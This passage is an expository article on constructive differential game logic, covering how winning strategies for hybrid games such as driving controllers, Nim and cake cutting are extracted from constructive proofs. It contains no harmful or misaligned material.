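# Constructive differential game logic and the extraction of executable winning strategies

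## Hybrid games, and why a proof that a strategy exists may not supply one

Constructive differential game logic (CdGL) is a formal logic for games between a controller and its environment, such as a car's driving software and the traffic, timing and physics it must handle. These games combine discrete decisions, such as whether to brake, with continuous motion governed by differential equations. A proof in CdGL that the controller can win contains a program that wins. *Constructive Hybrid Games* (Bohrer and Platzer, 2020) introduced the logic as a foundation for generating control and monitoring code for cyber-physical systems, which are machines such as cars and medical devices in which software controls a physical process.

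CdGL has two classical ancestors. Differential dynamic logic (dL) is a logic of hybrid systems, which combine discrete and continuous change but leave all open choices to a single party. Differential game logic (dGL) adds a second player. *Hybrid Systems & Games*, a set of course slides by Platzer, shows why this matters with a cart that one agent pushes with acceleration a and another with acceleration d, each free to pick 1 or −1 in every round. A dL model can record that these choices exist but not who makes which. A dL formula then treats all the choices alike, requiring either that some run reaches the goal, as if both agents were helping, or that every run does, as if both were hindering. A real controller makes its own choices to reach the goal, while other agents' choices may work against it, and the two kinds alternate for as long as the machine runs. Nesting dL formulas gives a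 fixed number of alternations, which is too few for a loop of unknown length.

### The moves

The two players are Angel, whose strategy we want to compute, and Demon. Angel is usually the controller, and Demon is the opponent or the environment. At any moment one player is active and makes the choices while the other is dormant. This usage comes from Bohrer and Platzer (2020), *Constructive Game Logic*, the paper on discrete games that came just before CdGL. The source papers use the names differently. Platzer (2014), in *Differential Game Logic*, uses Angel for whoever holds the choices when the game opens, and *Constructive Hybrid Games* uses it for whoever holds them at the moment.

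Eight operators generate every hybrid game. In the driving examples, x is the car's position, v its velocity, a its acceleration, A its maximum acceleration, B its maximum braking, and t a clock.

| Game | Rule | On the road |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ?φ (test) | The active player loses at once unless φ holds; otherwise nothing changes. | ?(a ≤ A): a controller that demands more than the engine can give loses. |
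| x := f (assignment) | x takes the value of f, and nobody chooses anything. | t := 0: the clock restarts. |
| x := ∗ (arbitrary assignment) | The active player picks any real number for x. | a := ∗: the controller picks an acceleration. |
| x′ = f & ψ (differential equation) | The state follows the equation for a duration the active player picks, and the domain constraint ψ must hold throughout. | x′ = v, v′ = a & v ≥ 0: the car moves, never backwards. |
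| α ∪ β (choice) | The active player picks which of the two games to play. | a := A ∪ a := −B: full throttle or full brakes. |
| α; β (sequence) | The players play α, then β. | Set the acceleration, then drive. |
| α∗ (repetition) | After each round the active player decides whether to play another, and must stop eventually. | One control decision after another until the car arrives. |
| αᵈ (dual) | The players swap roles while α lasts. | {x′ = v, v′ = a}ᵈ: the environment decides how long the car rolls before the controller acts again. |

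Put together, they give the core of the driving game in *Constructive Hybrid Games*:

{ a := ∗; ?(−B ≤ a ≤ A); t := 0; {x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0}ᵈ }∗

Angel starts as the active player. She picks an acceleration and must pass a test that it is physically possible. The clock restarts, and the dual operator gives Demon control of the differential equation, so he decides how long it runs. The domain constraint requires him to return control within T time units and before the car starts to roll backwards. Angel then decides whether to play another round. She does not have to announce the number of rounds in advance, because it may depend on what Demon does.

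Several familiar constructs are abbreviations. The dormant player's choice, α ∩ β, stands for {αᵈ ∪ βᵈ}ᵈ, where the outer dual gives away the choice and the inner duals give back control of whatever follows it. The dormant player's repetition, written α with a raised ×, is defined in the same way. The statement "if Q then α else β" is (?Q; α) ∪ (?¬Q; β), a choice between branches with opposite tests. Platzer notes that x := ∗ is also definable, by x′ = 1; x′ = −1, which increases x for as long as the player likes and then decreases it. Newer papers tend to treat these constructs as basic. In *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (2025) and *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026), Demon has his own operators, including !Q for a test that he loses when Q is false.

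Hybrid games differ from differential games, an older subject. According to KeYmaera's *Differential Game Logic for Hybrid Games*, an overview by the research group behind these logics, both players of a differential game feed inputs into the differential equation as it runs, whereas in a hybrid game the equation is deterministic and a player controls only how long it runs.

### Winning

A game sets the rules, including the ways to lose early, and the formula around it sets the goal. The formula ⟨α⟩φ means that Angel, starting as the active player, has a strategy to play α and end with φ true whatever Demon does. The formula [α]φ means that she has such a strategy starting as the dormant player. A winning strategy is a rule for one player's choices that achieves that player's goal however the opponent plays.

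Platzer illustrates this with two robots on a line. They start within distance 1 of each other at equal speeds, and Angel's robot must still be that close when play ends. In each round, Demon's robot accelerates or brakes, then Angel's does, then both move for up to one time unit. Demon picks the duration and the number of rounds. Angel can win by always matching his acceleration, which keeps the distance constant. If she has to move first in each round, she can no longer copy him, and the analysis becomes harder. Much of a game's difficulty comes from the order of moves, which a hybrid system cannot represent.

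dGL has a determinacy theorem. For every game α, goal φ and starting state, either the active player can force ¬φ or the dormant player can force φ, but never both. This depends on the rule that repetition must eventually stop. Suppose that Angel wants x = 0 in the game (x := 0 ∩ x := 1)∗. She decides whether to repeat, but Demon sets x to 0 or 1 in every round. If he always sets it to 1, she never wants to stop, and without the rule neither player would have a winning strategy. Because she has to stop at some point, Demon wins, unless x was 0 at the start and she chooses to play no rounds.

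Platzer also gives a proof system for dGL that is sound (it proves only true formulas) and complete relative to any sufficiently expressive base logic. This means that if all true formulas of the base logic are available as axioms, every true dGL formula has a proof. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because even for hybrid systems no program can list all the true formulas. Solving a game by working backwards from the goal, collecting the states from which one more round is enough, does not replace proof, because for hybrid games this process may need transfinitely many steps.

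If a controller can win, someone with enough base-logic facts can prove it, but the proof may not tell the controller what to do.

### A game that Angel wins and no program can play

dGL defines the meaning of a formula using winning regions rather than strategies. For a game α and a set X of goal states, the winning region ς_α(X) is the set of states from which the active player can force play into X. If the player can choose between α and β, the winning region ς_{α∪β}(X) is the union of ς_α(X) and ς_β(X). A state belongs to the union if it belongs to either set, so a proof of membership need not show which branch the player should choose.

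Mathematics also has proofs that show something exists without supplying an example. Hermann Weyl said that such proofs "inform the world that a treasure exists without disclosing its location". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics* (1997) gives a well-known proof of this kind, which shows that there are irrational numbers a and b for which a to the power b is rational. If √2 raised to the power √2 is rational, then a = b = √2 works. If it is irrational, then a can be that number and b can be √2, because a to the power b is then √2 squared, which is 2. One of the two pairs must work, but the proof does not show which.

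For a mathematician this may be a matter of taste. A controller has to move. Take the following game, in which Demon picks any real number and Angel must then say whether it is zero:

⟨{x := ∗}ᵈ; {?(x = 0) ∪ ?(x ≠ 0)}⟩ tt

Here tt is the formula that is always true, so Angel wins as long as she passes her test. Classically, she always wins, because either x = 0 or x ≠ 0, and she goes left in the first case and right in the second.

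Now suppose a program plays for Angel. A real number has infinitely many digits, so the program receives it as a series of ever better approximations and has to commit to a branch after reading finitely many of them. Suppose Demon picks 0. The program must go left at some stage, when the approximations it has read show only that x lies within some distance 2⁻ⁿ of zero. The number 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ is compatible with all of them. If Demon had picked that number and the program had read the same approximations, it would also have gone left, and lost. This argument assumes nothing about how the program works, so it applies to every program.

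Giving x as a formula or code does not help either. For any computer program P, let the nth binary digit of x be 0 if P is still running after n steps and 1 if it has stopped. Each digit is easy to compute, but x = 0 exactly when P runs forever, so a general test for zero would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

Programmers often write "if x = 0", but the computer compares stored approximations, so a sufficiently small positive number can pass for zero. For example, a controller might hold the brake if the car is exactly at the stop line and creep forward otherwise. A classical proof may treat those two cases separately and be correct in both, but it does not cover a run in which the car is in one case and the code behaves as if it were in the other.

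A better objection, from Platzer, is that once we know the states from which a player can win, the player only needs to search the currently available moves for one that stays inside this winning region. He adds that the search may be hard when the moves form a continuum. However, knowing the region is enough only if a program can test whether a state belongs to it. The zero game has just two moves, but the winning region of the left move is {0}, and checking whether the current state lies in that set is the original problem.

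Platzer's *Winning & Proving Hybrid Games* splits the determinacy theorem into two claims, that at least one player wins and that at most one does. The difficulty affects the first claim. Suppose the game is the single test ?(x = 0) and the dormant player's goal is impossible. The active player wins if x = 0, since she passes the test, and the dormant player wins if x ≠ 0, since the active player breaks the rules. A program that reported the winner would therefore decide whether x = 0. The second claim avoids the difficulty, because two opposing winning strategies, played against each other, would end in a state where φ is both true and false.

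Either of two small changes makes the zero game playable. The first is to let Demon pick only fractions, which makes equality a finite calculation. *Constructive Game Logic* restricts its variables to rational numbers for this reason. The second keeps the real numbers but makes the tests overlap, using ?(|x| < δ) ∪ ?(|x| > 0) for some tolerance δ > 0. The program estimates |x| to within δ/3, takes the left branch if the estimate is below δ/2, and takes the right branch otherwise. The chosen test always passes, and both tests pass when |x| is strictly between 0 and δ. The resulting statement is weaker because the left test now checks that x is close to zero rather than equal to it.

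### Constructive logic and proofs as programs

In constructive logic, a proof that some x has a property must construct such an x and show that it has the property. A proof that every x has the property must give a method that proves it for any given x. A proof of "φ or ψ" must specify one of the two and prove it. A proof of "φ and ψ" must prove both, and a proof of "if φ then ψ" must give a method that turns any proof of φ into a proof of ψ. A proof of "not φ" must derive a contradiction from φ.

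Under this reading, the law of excluded middle, "φ or not φ" for every φ, would amount to a universal method for settling questions. Constructive logic does not treat the law as false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics* explains that the law may be provable for a particular statement, which then counts as decidable, but that constructive logic lacks a general method covering all statements. A constructive proof may therefore still split into cases, provided that a program can determine which case holds.

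The readings above sound like moves in a game, and in *Constructive Game Logic* they are. The paper takes comparisons and the two modalities as basic and defines the logical words from them:

- "φ or ψ" is ⟨?φ ∪ ?ψ⟩tt. Angel picks a side and has to prove it.
- "φ and ψ" is ⟨?φ⟩ψ. She proves φ, and then ψ must hold.
- "If φ then ψ" is [?φ]ψ. Demon is active and presents φ, and Angel must answer with ψ.
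- "There is an x with φ" is ⟨x := ∗⟩φ, where Angel supplies the number.
- "For all x, φ" is [x := ∗]φ, where Demon supplies it.

The zero game thus expresses the sentence "every real number is either zero or not zero" as moves. A constructive proof of that sentence would be a program that plays the game, and no such program exists.

Proofs and programs match in this way throughout constructive logic. Logicians call this the Curry–Howard correspondence, after Haskell Curry and William Howard. A proposition corresponds to a type, which specifies what a program must deliver. A proof corresponds to a program that meets the specification, and simplifying the proof corresponds to running the program. A proof of "for every x there is a y such that ..." is a function that takes x and returns y with evidence that y is correct.

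For games, a proof of ⟨α⟩φ or [α]φ is a program that makes Angel's choices and reaches φ against any opponent. Different proofs of the same formula can contain different strategies, such as cautious driving and fast driving that both reach the goal safely. Angel must play by computable rules, but Demon may do anything the game allows, because Demon's moves can represent the weather or other drivers, which need not be computable. CdGL extends this from discrete games to games with differential equations, which requires constructive real numbers and a translation of formulas into type theory.

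Extracting strategies from proofs also has a practical advantage, since a person can help with the hard part. Finding a winning strategy for an arbitrary hybrid game is undecidable, so fully automatic tools handle only special classes of games. Finding a proof is undecidable too, but people regularly prove such theorems with computer assistance. *Constructive Hybrid Games* argues that once they have a proof, they also have the strategy.

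### Perfect information and zero-sum play

CdGL inherits its picture of the players from dGL, and two assumptions in that picture limit what a proof can promise.

The players have perfect information. Both see the entire state at every moment, including everything the other has done. Bohrer and Platzer show the consequence with a coin toss, again in their paper on discrete games:

{coin := 0 ∩ coin := 1}; {guess := 0 ∪ guess := 1}; ?(guess = coin)

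When Demon sets a coin and Angel guesses its side, Angel always wins because she can read the variable "coin" before she guesses. The game involves no chance, since Demon chooses the side deliberately. A vehicle's strategy may likewise rely on a variable that no sensor measures, and a program extracted from the proof of that strategy would lack one of its inputs. One proposal, left to future work, is to limit the variables that a strategy may read. Simultaneous moves are also missing because strategies can read every variable, whereas a player who moves at the same time as the opponent cannot see the opponent's move.

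Play is also zero-sum, so exactly one player wins. Real situations are often not zero-sum, and Platzer distinguishes true competition from competition that an analyst assumes in order to cover the worst case. The driving game assumes the second kind when it lets Demon time the control cycles. A processor's scheduler is not designed to make the car crash, but a controller that wins whatever timing Demon chooses also wins with the scheduler's timing.

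This caution makes some safe situations unprovable. For example, two pilots on converging courses want to fly in different directions, but neither wants a collision. Butte and Platzer (2025), in *Semi-Competitive Differential Game Logic*, give each player a separate goal. Their formula ⟨α⟩(P, Q) means that Angel can achieve P, knowing that Demon is trying to achieve Q. The players cooperate when it helps them and compete otherwise. A player who can win chooses a winning option that also lets the other win, if there is one, while a player who cannot win does not help the other.

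In one example, two aircraft restock on the ground. Angel needs exactly 3 litres of orange juice and Demon needs exactly 5 litres of tomato juice, but each can fill only the other's tank. Angel pours first. In the zero-sum game she loses, because Demon has no reason to stop at 3 litres. In the semi-competitive game she pours exactly 5, so both can still win, and Demon pours exactly 3. If she stopped at 4, he would already have lost, and she could no longer count on his help.

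Butte and Platzer prove that Angel wins a semi-competitive game exactly when either she would win it against a hostile Demon or a single player making everyone's choices could reach both goals at once. When the two goals are exact opposites, only the first case can occur, and the logic reduces to dGL. The additional wins depend on Demon acting to reach his own goal, so a collision-avoidance proof that uses them does not cover a pilot who misreads the situation or does not care.

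*Three-player Differential Game Logic* (Butte, 2026) extends the idea to three players who may form coalitions, and shows that the resulting logic still reduces to the logic of two-player games. Both extensions keep perfect information, and both are classical logics built on winning regions, so a proof in either can establish that a strategy exists without containing a program that plays it.

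## Discrete games: how a proof becomes a strategy

Constructive game logic (CGL) has every operator of hybrid games except differential equations. Bohrer and Platzer built it on Parikh's game logic, a 1980s logic for two-player games, and added numbers and constructive proofs. Its variables hold fractions, and a term may be any computable function of them, including a remainder. Because CGL has no continuous motion, each move in a strategy is fairly easy to trace back to the proof step that produced it.

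### A program for Angel and none for Demon

CGL defines the meaning of a formula through programs called realizers. A realizer for ⟨α⟩φ or [α]φ makes Angel's moves in α and finishes with evidence for φ. That evidence is another realizer, because φ can contain further games. If φ is a comparison, such as x ≥ 0, the evidence is an empty token, because a computer can compare two fractions without further information.

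Only Angel has a realizer, because only she has to play by computable rules. Bohrer and Platzer considered giving each player a realizer but decided against it, because a realizer for Demon would restrict him to computable rules too.

Play starts from a pair (a, ω), where a is Angel's realizer and ω is the state. When Angel has a choice, a computes that choice from the state and returns the program for the rest of the game. When Demon has a choice, play branches on every move open to him. If he may set x to any rational number, there is one branch for each value. Angel wins if every branch ends with φ true or with Demon breaking the rules. The definition doesn't include Demon's strategy, so a program need not be able to carry that strategy out. Angel can't read it either, and has to work from the state Demon leaves.

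To pass a test ?φ, Demon must give Angel a realizer for φ, which her program may use later. If no realizer exists, he loses immediately.

In this small game, Demon picks a number and Angel may flip its sign:

⟨{x := ∗}ᵈ; {x := x ∪ x := −x}⟩ x ≥ 0

The realizer is Λx : ℚ. ((if x < 0 then 1 else 0),). It takes Demon's number as input, chooses the right branch (1) if the number is negative and the left branch (0) otherwise, and finishes with the empty token for the condition x ≥ 0.

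A realizer can also store evidence for later use. In [?(x > 0); {x := x + 1}∗] ∃y (y ≤ x ∧ y > 0), Demon proves that x is positive and then increases it as often as he likes. Angel's realizer stores the original value of x and Demon's evidence that it is positive. However many rounds he plays, she offers the stored value as y and reuses his evidence to prove y > 0.

Some questions remain undecidable even with fractions. Suppose the variable c encodes a computer program, the game α simulates one step of that program, and φ is the formula ⟨α∗⟩(halted = 1). A realizer for "φ or not φ" that worked for every c would solve the halting problem. CGL must therefore give up the determinacy theorem of dGL, and this affects the definition of the dual operator. Classically, ⟨αᵈ⟩φ can equivalently mean that Angel wins α in the dormant role or that the active player of α cannot force φ to be false. The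 two meanings differ in CGL, because showing that an opponent cannot succeed does not supply a strategy. Bohrer and Platzer define ⟨αᵈ⟩φ by the first meaning, so it is the same as [α]φ.

### Proof terms

Realizers define what a formula means, but reasoning about them directly is impractical for a large game, so CGL has a calculus of proof rules. Its basic statement, Γ ⊢ M : φ, means that M proves φ from the assumptions Γ. The proof term M is a proof written as an expression in a small functional programming language. The kind of term depends on the operator and on whose turn it is.

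| Formula | Proof term | What it adds to the strategy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ⟨?φ⟩ψ | A pair ⟨M, N⟩ | M passes the test and N reaches ψ. |
| [α ∪ β]φ | A pair [M, N] | M is ready if Demon picks α, and N if he picks β. |
| ⟨α ∪ β⟩φ | A tagged choice, ⟨ℓ·M⟩ or ⟨r·M⟩ | The tag is Angel's move, left or right, and M plays on. |
| [?φ]ψ | A function λp : φ. M | M plays on and may use Demon's evidence p. |
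| ⟨x := ∗⟩φ | A witness f with a proof M | Angel sets x to f, and M plays on. |
| [x := ∗]φ | A function λx : ℚ. M | M plays on with the number Demon picked. |
| ⟨α∗⟩φ | A terminating loop | Angel repeats α until a measure of progress reaches 0. |
| [α∗]φ | An invariant J with a proof that each round restores it | Angel keeps J true for as long as Demon plays. |

CGL needs no separate proof terms for the logical connectives, because it defines them as games. A proof of "φ and ψ" is a pair, and a proof of "if φ then ψ" is a function from evidence for φ to evidence for ψ. A proof of "φ or ψ" is a tag that picks one side, followed by a pair that proves that side and the trivial goal tt. A proof of "there is an x" provides a witness, and a proof of "for all x" is a function.

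Applying the function λp : φ. M leaves the game state unchanged, but the body of λx : ℚ. M runs after x has changed. Earlier assumptions about x would then refer to the wrong number, so the rule renames the old x to a fresh variable y in all of them. Ordinary assignments work the same way. After x := x + 1, the proof has the new assumption x = y + 1, and its earlier assumptions about x are now about y.

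Sequences and duals involve no choice. To prove ⟨α; β⟩φ, one proves ⟨α⟩⟨β⟩φ, meaning that Angel plays α to reach a state where she can win β. To prove ⟨αᵈ⟩φ, one proves [α]φ.

In many modal logics, [α](φ → ψ) and [α]φ together give [α]ψ. This fails for games. Suppose Angel is the dormant player in x := 0 ∩ x := 1, where the choice is hers. She can make x = 0 true by picking 0, and "if x = 0 then ff" true by picking 1, where ff is the formula that is always false, but she cannot make ff true. The proofs that she can achieve the first two goals contain different strategies, and she can follow only one of them. CGL has a weaker rule called monotonicity, under which Angel can win α with goal ψ if she can win it with goal φ and φ implies ψ.

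### Loops and arithmetic

When Angel controls a loop, she must stop eventually, and the proof has to show that she will. She chooses a condition J and a measure m that cannot decrease forever. Then she proves that

- J holds at the start;
- whenever J holds and m is not yet 0, she can play one round that keeps J true and lowers m;
- if J holds and m is 0, the goal holds.

Suppose a counter c starts at 10 and Demon subtracts 1 or 2 each round. Angel wins if she stops with c between 0 and 2. To be sure of winning, she has to watch the counter rather than fix the number of rounds in advance, because she needs at least 8 rounds if Demon always subtracts 1 and at most 5 if he always subtracts 2. Let J be the condition that c is a whole number and at least 1, and let m be c − 2, or 0 once c is 2 or less. When c is at least 3, either subtraction keeps J true and lowers m. The resulting program checks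 m before each round and stops when m reaches 0.

If Demon controls the loop, Angel cannot make it end. She instead needs an invariant, which is a condition J that holds at the start, that implies the goal, and that she can restore after any round. The proof that she can restore J is her strategy for every round.

Once these rules have dealt with all the games, only arithmetic is left. The "split" rule proves that f ≤ g or f > g for any two terms, and a program can compute which holds. For other arithmetic facts, Bohrer and Platzer provide a rule that accepts any first-order formula that has a realizer, but they don't explain how to find the realizer. They describe this rule as non-effective and leave the axioms of rational arithmetic to future work. This omission matters little for a plain comparison, whose realizer is the empty token. But if the fact contains an "or" or a "there is" that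 Angel's strategy relies on, somebody has to supply the program that makes the choice.

### A game of Nim

In the version of Nim that Bohrer and Platzer use, two players take turns reducing a counter by 1, 2 or 3, and whoever empties it loses:

Nim = {Turn; Turnᵈ}∗

Turn is the game {s₁ ∪ s₂ ∪ s₃}; ?(c > 0), in which sₖ subtracts k from the counter c. The active player moves first in each round, then the other player chooses from the same three options through the dual operator. The winner depends on the remainder when c is divided by 4.

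- If c mod 4 is 1, the dormant player can keep it at 1 after every round: c > 0 → c mod 4 = 1 → [Nim] c mod 4 = 1.
- If c mod 4 is 0, 2 or 3, the active player can bring the counter down to 2, 3 or 4: c > 0 → c mod 4 ∈ {0, 2, 3} → ⟨Nim⟩ c ∈ {2, 3, 4}.

In the first case, the active player eventually faces a counter of 1 and has no legal move. In the second case, the active player wins on the next move by leaving 1. Every positive whole number has one of these remainders, so a program can work out who wins any game of Nim. It cannot do this for games in general.

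Suppose Angel is active and c = 10. Her proof is a terminating loop whose condition J is that c is positive and its remainder is 0, 2 or 3. The proof splits each round between her move and Demon's. She first shows that she can always leave a positive counter with remainder 1. Because J allows three remainders, the proof has to inspect the counter. If the remainder is 3, she subtracts 2. If it is 2, she subtracts 1. Otherwise it is 0, and she subtracts 3. The tags for subtracting 1, 2 and 3 are ℓ, r·ℓ and r·r, because a choice among three games is a choice between the first game and the other two.

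She then shows that all three of Demon's replies restore J, since they change a remainder of 1 to 0, 3 or 2. The monotonicity rule joins the two halves, so the proof has three cases for Angel and three for Demon instead of nine combined cases.

The loop also needs a measure of progress. The proof term in the extended version of Bohrer and Platzer's paper uses the whole-number quotient of c by 4, which can fail to decrease. For example, it stays at 2 if Angel and Demon each take 1 from a counter of 10. Using the quotient of c − 1 by 4 instead repairs the proof, because it drops by exactly 1 in every round and is 0 exactly when c is 2, 3 or 4.

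A game from 10 could go as follows.

| Counter | Move | Where it comes from in the proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Angel takes 1, leaving 9. | The remainder is 2, and that case carries the tag ℓ. |
| 9 | Demon takes 2, leaving 7. | The proof has a case for each of his moves. This one shows that J holds again and that the measure has dropped from 2 to 1. |
| 7 | Angel takes 2, leaving 5. | The remainder is 3, and that case carries the tag r·ℓ. |
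| 5 | Demon takes 1, leaving 4. | J holds again, and the measure has dropped to 0. |
| 4 | Angel stops. | The measure is 0, so the loop ends with c in {2, 3, 4}. |

If they played on, she would take 3 and leave 1, and any move by Demon would then lose. If Demon had taken 1 from 9 instead of 2, she would have faced 8, whose remainder is 0. That case has the tag r·r, so she would have taken 3, again leaving 5.

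In the dormant player's proof, J is the condition that c is positive with remainder 1. Demon moves first, and the condition at the midpoint is the disjunction "the remainder is 2, or 3, or 0". A constructive proof of a disjunction contains a tag showing which side holds, and here Demon's move determines the tag. Angel's strategy reads the tag without having to examine the counter. If Demon took k, Angel takes 4 − k, so each round removes exactly 4.

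### Cutting a cake

Two people want to divide a cake fairly. The active player cuts it into pieces of size x and y, and the dormant player decides who gets which:

CC = Cut; {{a := x; d := y} ∩ {a := y; d := x}}

In the game Cut, the active player picks a fraction x from 0 to 1, and y becomes 1 − x. The variable a is the active player's share, and d is the dormant player's. Each player can guarantee at least half, so both ⟨CC⟩ a ≥ 0.5 and [CC] d ≥ 0.5 hold.

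When Angel cuts, her proof begins with the witness 0.5, which makes both pieces size 0.5. It then gives a pair of proofs, one for each way Demon can hand out the pieces. When Angel chooses, her proof is a function that takes Demon's x as input and checks whether x ≤ 0.5. If it is, she takes y, and otherwise she takes x.

The chooser's strategy depends on an exact comparison, which a program can always make for fractions but not always for real numbers. With real numbers, the chooser could therefore only guarantee a share as close to half as she likes. The cutter's strategy needs no comparison, so 0.5 would work equally well with real numbers.

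### From the proof to the program

Bohrer and Platzer prove that the calculus is sound, meaning that whenever Γ ⊢ M : φ, a single realizer turns evidence for the assumptions Γ into evidence for φ in every state. They take each proof rule in turn and show how to build a realizer for its conclusion from realizers for its premises. A tag in the proof term M becomes a 0 or a 1 paired with a program that plays the rest of the game. A function in M becomes a function in the realizer, and a terminating loop becomes a recursive program. An invariant becomes a stream that can supply another round whenever Demon demands one.

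The Strategy Property follows from this. If CGL proves ⟨α⟩φ, there is a realizer that plays α as the active player and wins with goal φ, and if CGL proves [α]φ, there is one that wins as the dormant player. Since the proof of the theorem shows how to build the realizer, it amounts to an algorithm for extracting strategies. Applied to the active player's proof of Nim, with the repaired measure, it produces a program that behaves like this:

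1. Divide c − 1 by 4, ignoring any remainder. If the result is 0, stop.
2. Subtract 2 if c mod 4 is 3, subtract 1 if it is 2, and subtract 3 otherwise.
3. Wait for Demon's move, then return to step 1.

This algorithm had not been implemented in the 2020 paper, and implementing it was the first item on the list of future work. Bohrer and Platzer report in slides that a proof checker and a synthesizer followed for the extension to continuous systems. The theorem guarantees that the program wins, but does not limit how long the program takes to choose a move.

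The Strategy Property also applies to existing classical proofs that happen to use only constructive steps, so strategies can be extracted from them too.

The Existential Property concerns single steps. If CGL proves that some x satisfies φ, then a computable function of the state produces such an x. This function may need operations that don't appear in the formula. For example, suppose y must equal x when x ≥ 0 and −x when x < 0. The formula uses only polynomials, but the witness for y is |x|, which is not a polynomial. CGL therefore allows any computable function as a term.

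The Disjunction Property is the corresponding result for "φ or ψ". If "φ or ψ" has a proof in CGL without assumptions, there is a computable function that takes the state and returns a side that holds there. In many constructive logics, such a proof guarantees that one of the two sides is provable by itself. This fails in CGL, where "x > 0 or x < 1" is provable but neither side is true in every state.

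All three results have short proofs, which Bohrer and Platzer say is by design. The hard part was finding a semantics in which a computable Angel plays against an unrestricted Demon, and adapting the proof rules to it.

A second way to run a proof is to simplify it. A function applied to an argument reduces to its body with the argument filled in. Taking the first half of a pair ⟨M, N⟩ reduces to M, and a case distinction on a choice that already carries the tag ℓ reduces to the left case. A terminating loop unfolds into a test of its measure, after which the loop either stops or plays one round and continues as the same loop. Simplification also removes monotonicity steps, so the two halves of the Nim proof merge into a single proof that follows the order of play.

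None of this looks at the state of the game. A simplified proof of Nim still contains the question "what is c mod 4?", because the answer is available only during play. A proof term is normal when any remaining choice that depends on the state is at the outermost level and the rest needs no further simplification for now. Bohrer and Platzer prove two lemmas about this process, for proofs without assumptions:

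- Progress: every proof term is either normal or can take another step.
- Preservation: each step leaves a proof of the same formula.

Together they ensure that simplification never gets stuck and never changes what the proof establishes. They do not by themselves ensure that simplification finishes. An invariant could unfold forever, one round after another, so the rules delay the next round until it is needed. Normal proofs are mainly useful for software, because a tool that handles only normal proofs is easier to write than one that handles any proof.

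### Earlier constructive dynamic logics

Dynamic logics, the family that includes dL, have operators for what is true after a program runs. Several people had tried to make these logics constructive before CGL.

In *Tableaux for constructive concurrent dynamic logic*, Wijesekera and Nerode (2005) treated programs with parallel parts. They asked which statements must be true given only partial information about the results of a program's tests and assignments. They proved their system complete, but its proofs can be infinite trees with infinitely many branches at a node. They planned a finite version for a sequel. One of their stated goals was to extract concurrent programs from constructive proofs, but their logic has no proof terms. Its classical counterpart is a proper fragment of game logic.

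In *Towards intuitionistic dynamic logic*, Degen and Werner (2007) proposed the beginnings of a constructive version of propositional dynamic logic, which has no numbers or numeric variables, and described several serious open problems. According to Bohrer and Platzer, Degen and Werner sought an existential property for their logic but doubted that their rule for proving implications was practical, because no simple check of the formulas shows when the rule applies.

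Norihiro Kamide came closest to treating proofs as programs, with a 2010 calculus that attaches functional programs to proofs about programs. It covers a small part of propositional dynamic logic and lacks tests, monotonicity and unbounded loops. A strategy needs tests to depend on evidence from the other player, and unbounded loops to play Nim from an arbitrary starting number.

Nathan Fulton and Platzer had also developed proof terms for dL, but those terms let a second program recheck a classical proof and need not contain a strategy. CGL was the first constructive logic of games. The proof of an existential property for CGL, a dynamic logic with numbers and quantifiers, also settled a question that Degen and Werner had considered out of reach.

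## What a winning strategy is when the game includes differential equations

CdGL adds differential equations to the discrete games of CGL, so a move can consist of letting a physical system evolve for some length of time. Its variables hold real numbers instead of rational numbers. Bohrer and Platzer designed realizers specifically for games in CGL, but for CdGL they translate a game and a goal into a type in an existing style of type theory. A winning strategy is any program of that type.

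### Games as types

Under the Curry–Howard correspondence, a statement is a type whose values are its proofs, so a statement without a proof is an empty type. Bohrer and Platzer assume a theory similar to the one behind Coq, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks mathematical proofs. They build most strategies from four kinds of type:

- A product A × B contains pairs, with one value from A and one from B.
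- A sum A + B contains values from either type, each with a tag that shows which type it came from.
- A dependent pair Σv : A. B(v) contains a value v together with a value of type B(v). The second type depends on v.
- A dependent function Πv : A. B(v) is a program that takes any v in A and returns a value of type B(v).

The type Σv : ℝ. (v² = 2) contains real numbers paired with proofs that their squares equal 2. A program of type Πv : ℝ. (v² ≥ 0) takes any real number and returns a proof that its square is not negative.

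The truth of a formula depends on the state of the game, so a formula is represented as a function from states to types. A goal P is such a function, and for a state s, P(s) is the type of proofs that s meets the goal. In the table below, ⟨α⟩P(s) is the type of Angel's strategies for reaching P from s when she starts as the active player, and [α]P(s) is the corresponding type when she starts as the dormant player. The state s[x ↦ v] is s with x changed to v, and A → B is an ordinary function type.

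| Game | Angel active: ⟨α⟩P(s) | Angel dormant: [α]P(s) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ?ψ | ψ(s) × P(s) | ψ(s) → P(s) |
| x := f | P(s[x ↦ f(s)]) | P(s[x ↦ f(s)]) |
| x := ∗ | Σv : ℝ. P(s[x ↦ v]) | Πv : ℝ. P(s[x ↦ v]) |
| α ∪ β | ⟨α⟩P(s) + ⟨β⟩P(s) | [α]P(s) × [β]P(s) |
| α; β | ⟨α⟩(⟨β⟩P)(s) | [α]([β]P)(s) |
| αᵈ | [α]P(s) | ⟨α⟩P(s) |
| x′ = f & ψ | A duration, a solution, and proofs of ψ and P | A function from any duration and solution satisfying ψ to a proof of P |
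| α∗ | Least solution of W(s) = P(s) + ⟨α⟩W(s) | Greatest solution of V(s) = P(s) × [α]V(s) |

Angel's strategy contains the choices she makes, and it either takes Demon's choices as inputs or includes a response to each option. For α ∪ β, where Angel chooses the branch, her strategy is an element of a sum type whose tag records which branch to take. The union of winning regions in dGL does not record this.

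The order of moves determines the order of Σ and Π in the type of Angel's strategies. Suppose Demon picks x, then Angel picks y and wants y > x. Her strategies have the type Πv : ℝ. Σw : ℝ. (w > v), and one of them returns v + 1 with a proof that it is greater than v. If she has to pick first, the type is Σw : ℝ. Πv : ℝ. (w > v), which is empty because no real number is greater than every real number.

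A formula is valid if a single program proves it in every state. The program may inspect the state, but only through computable operations.

### Loops that stop and loops that need not

When Angel controls a loop, she has a strategy W(s) if she can either stop now and prove the goal or play a round that ends in a state where she again has such a strategy. This gives the equation in the table, which can have several solutions.

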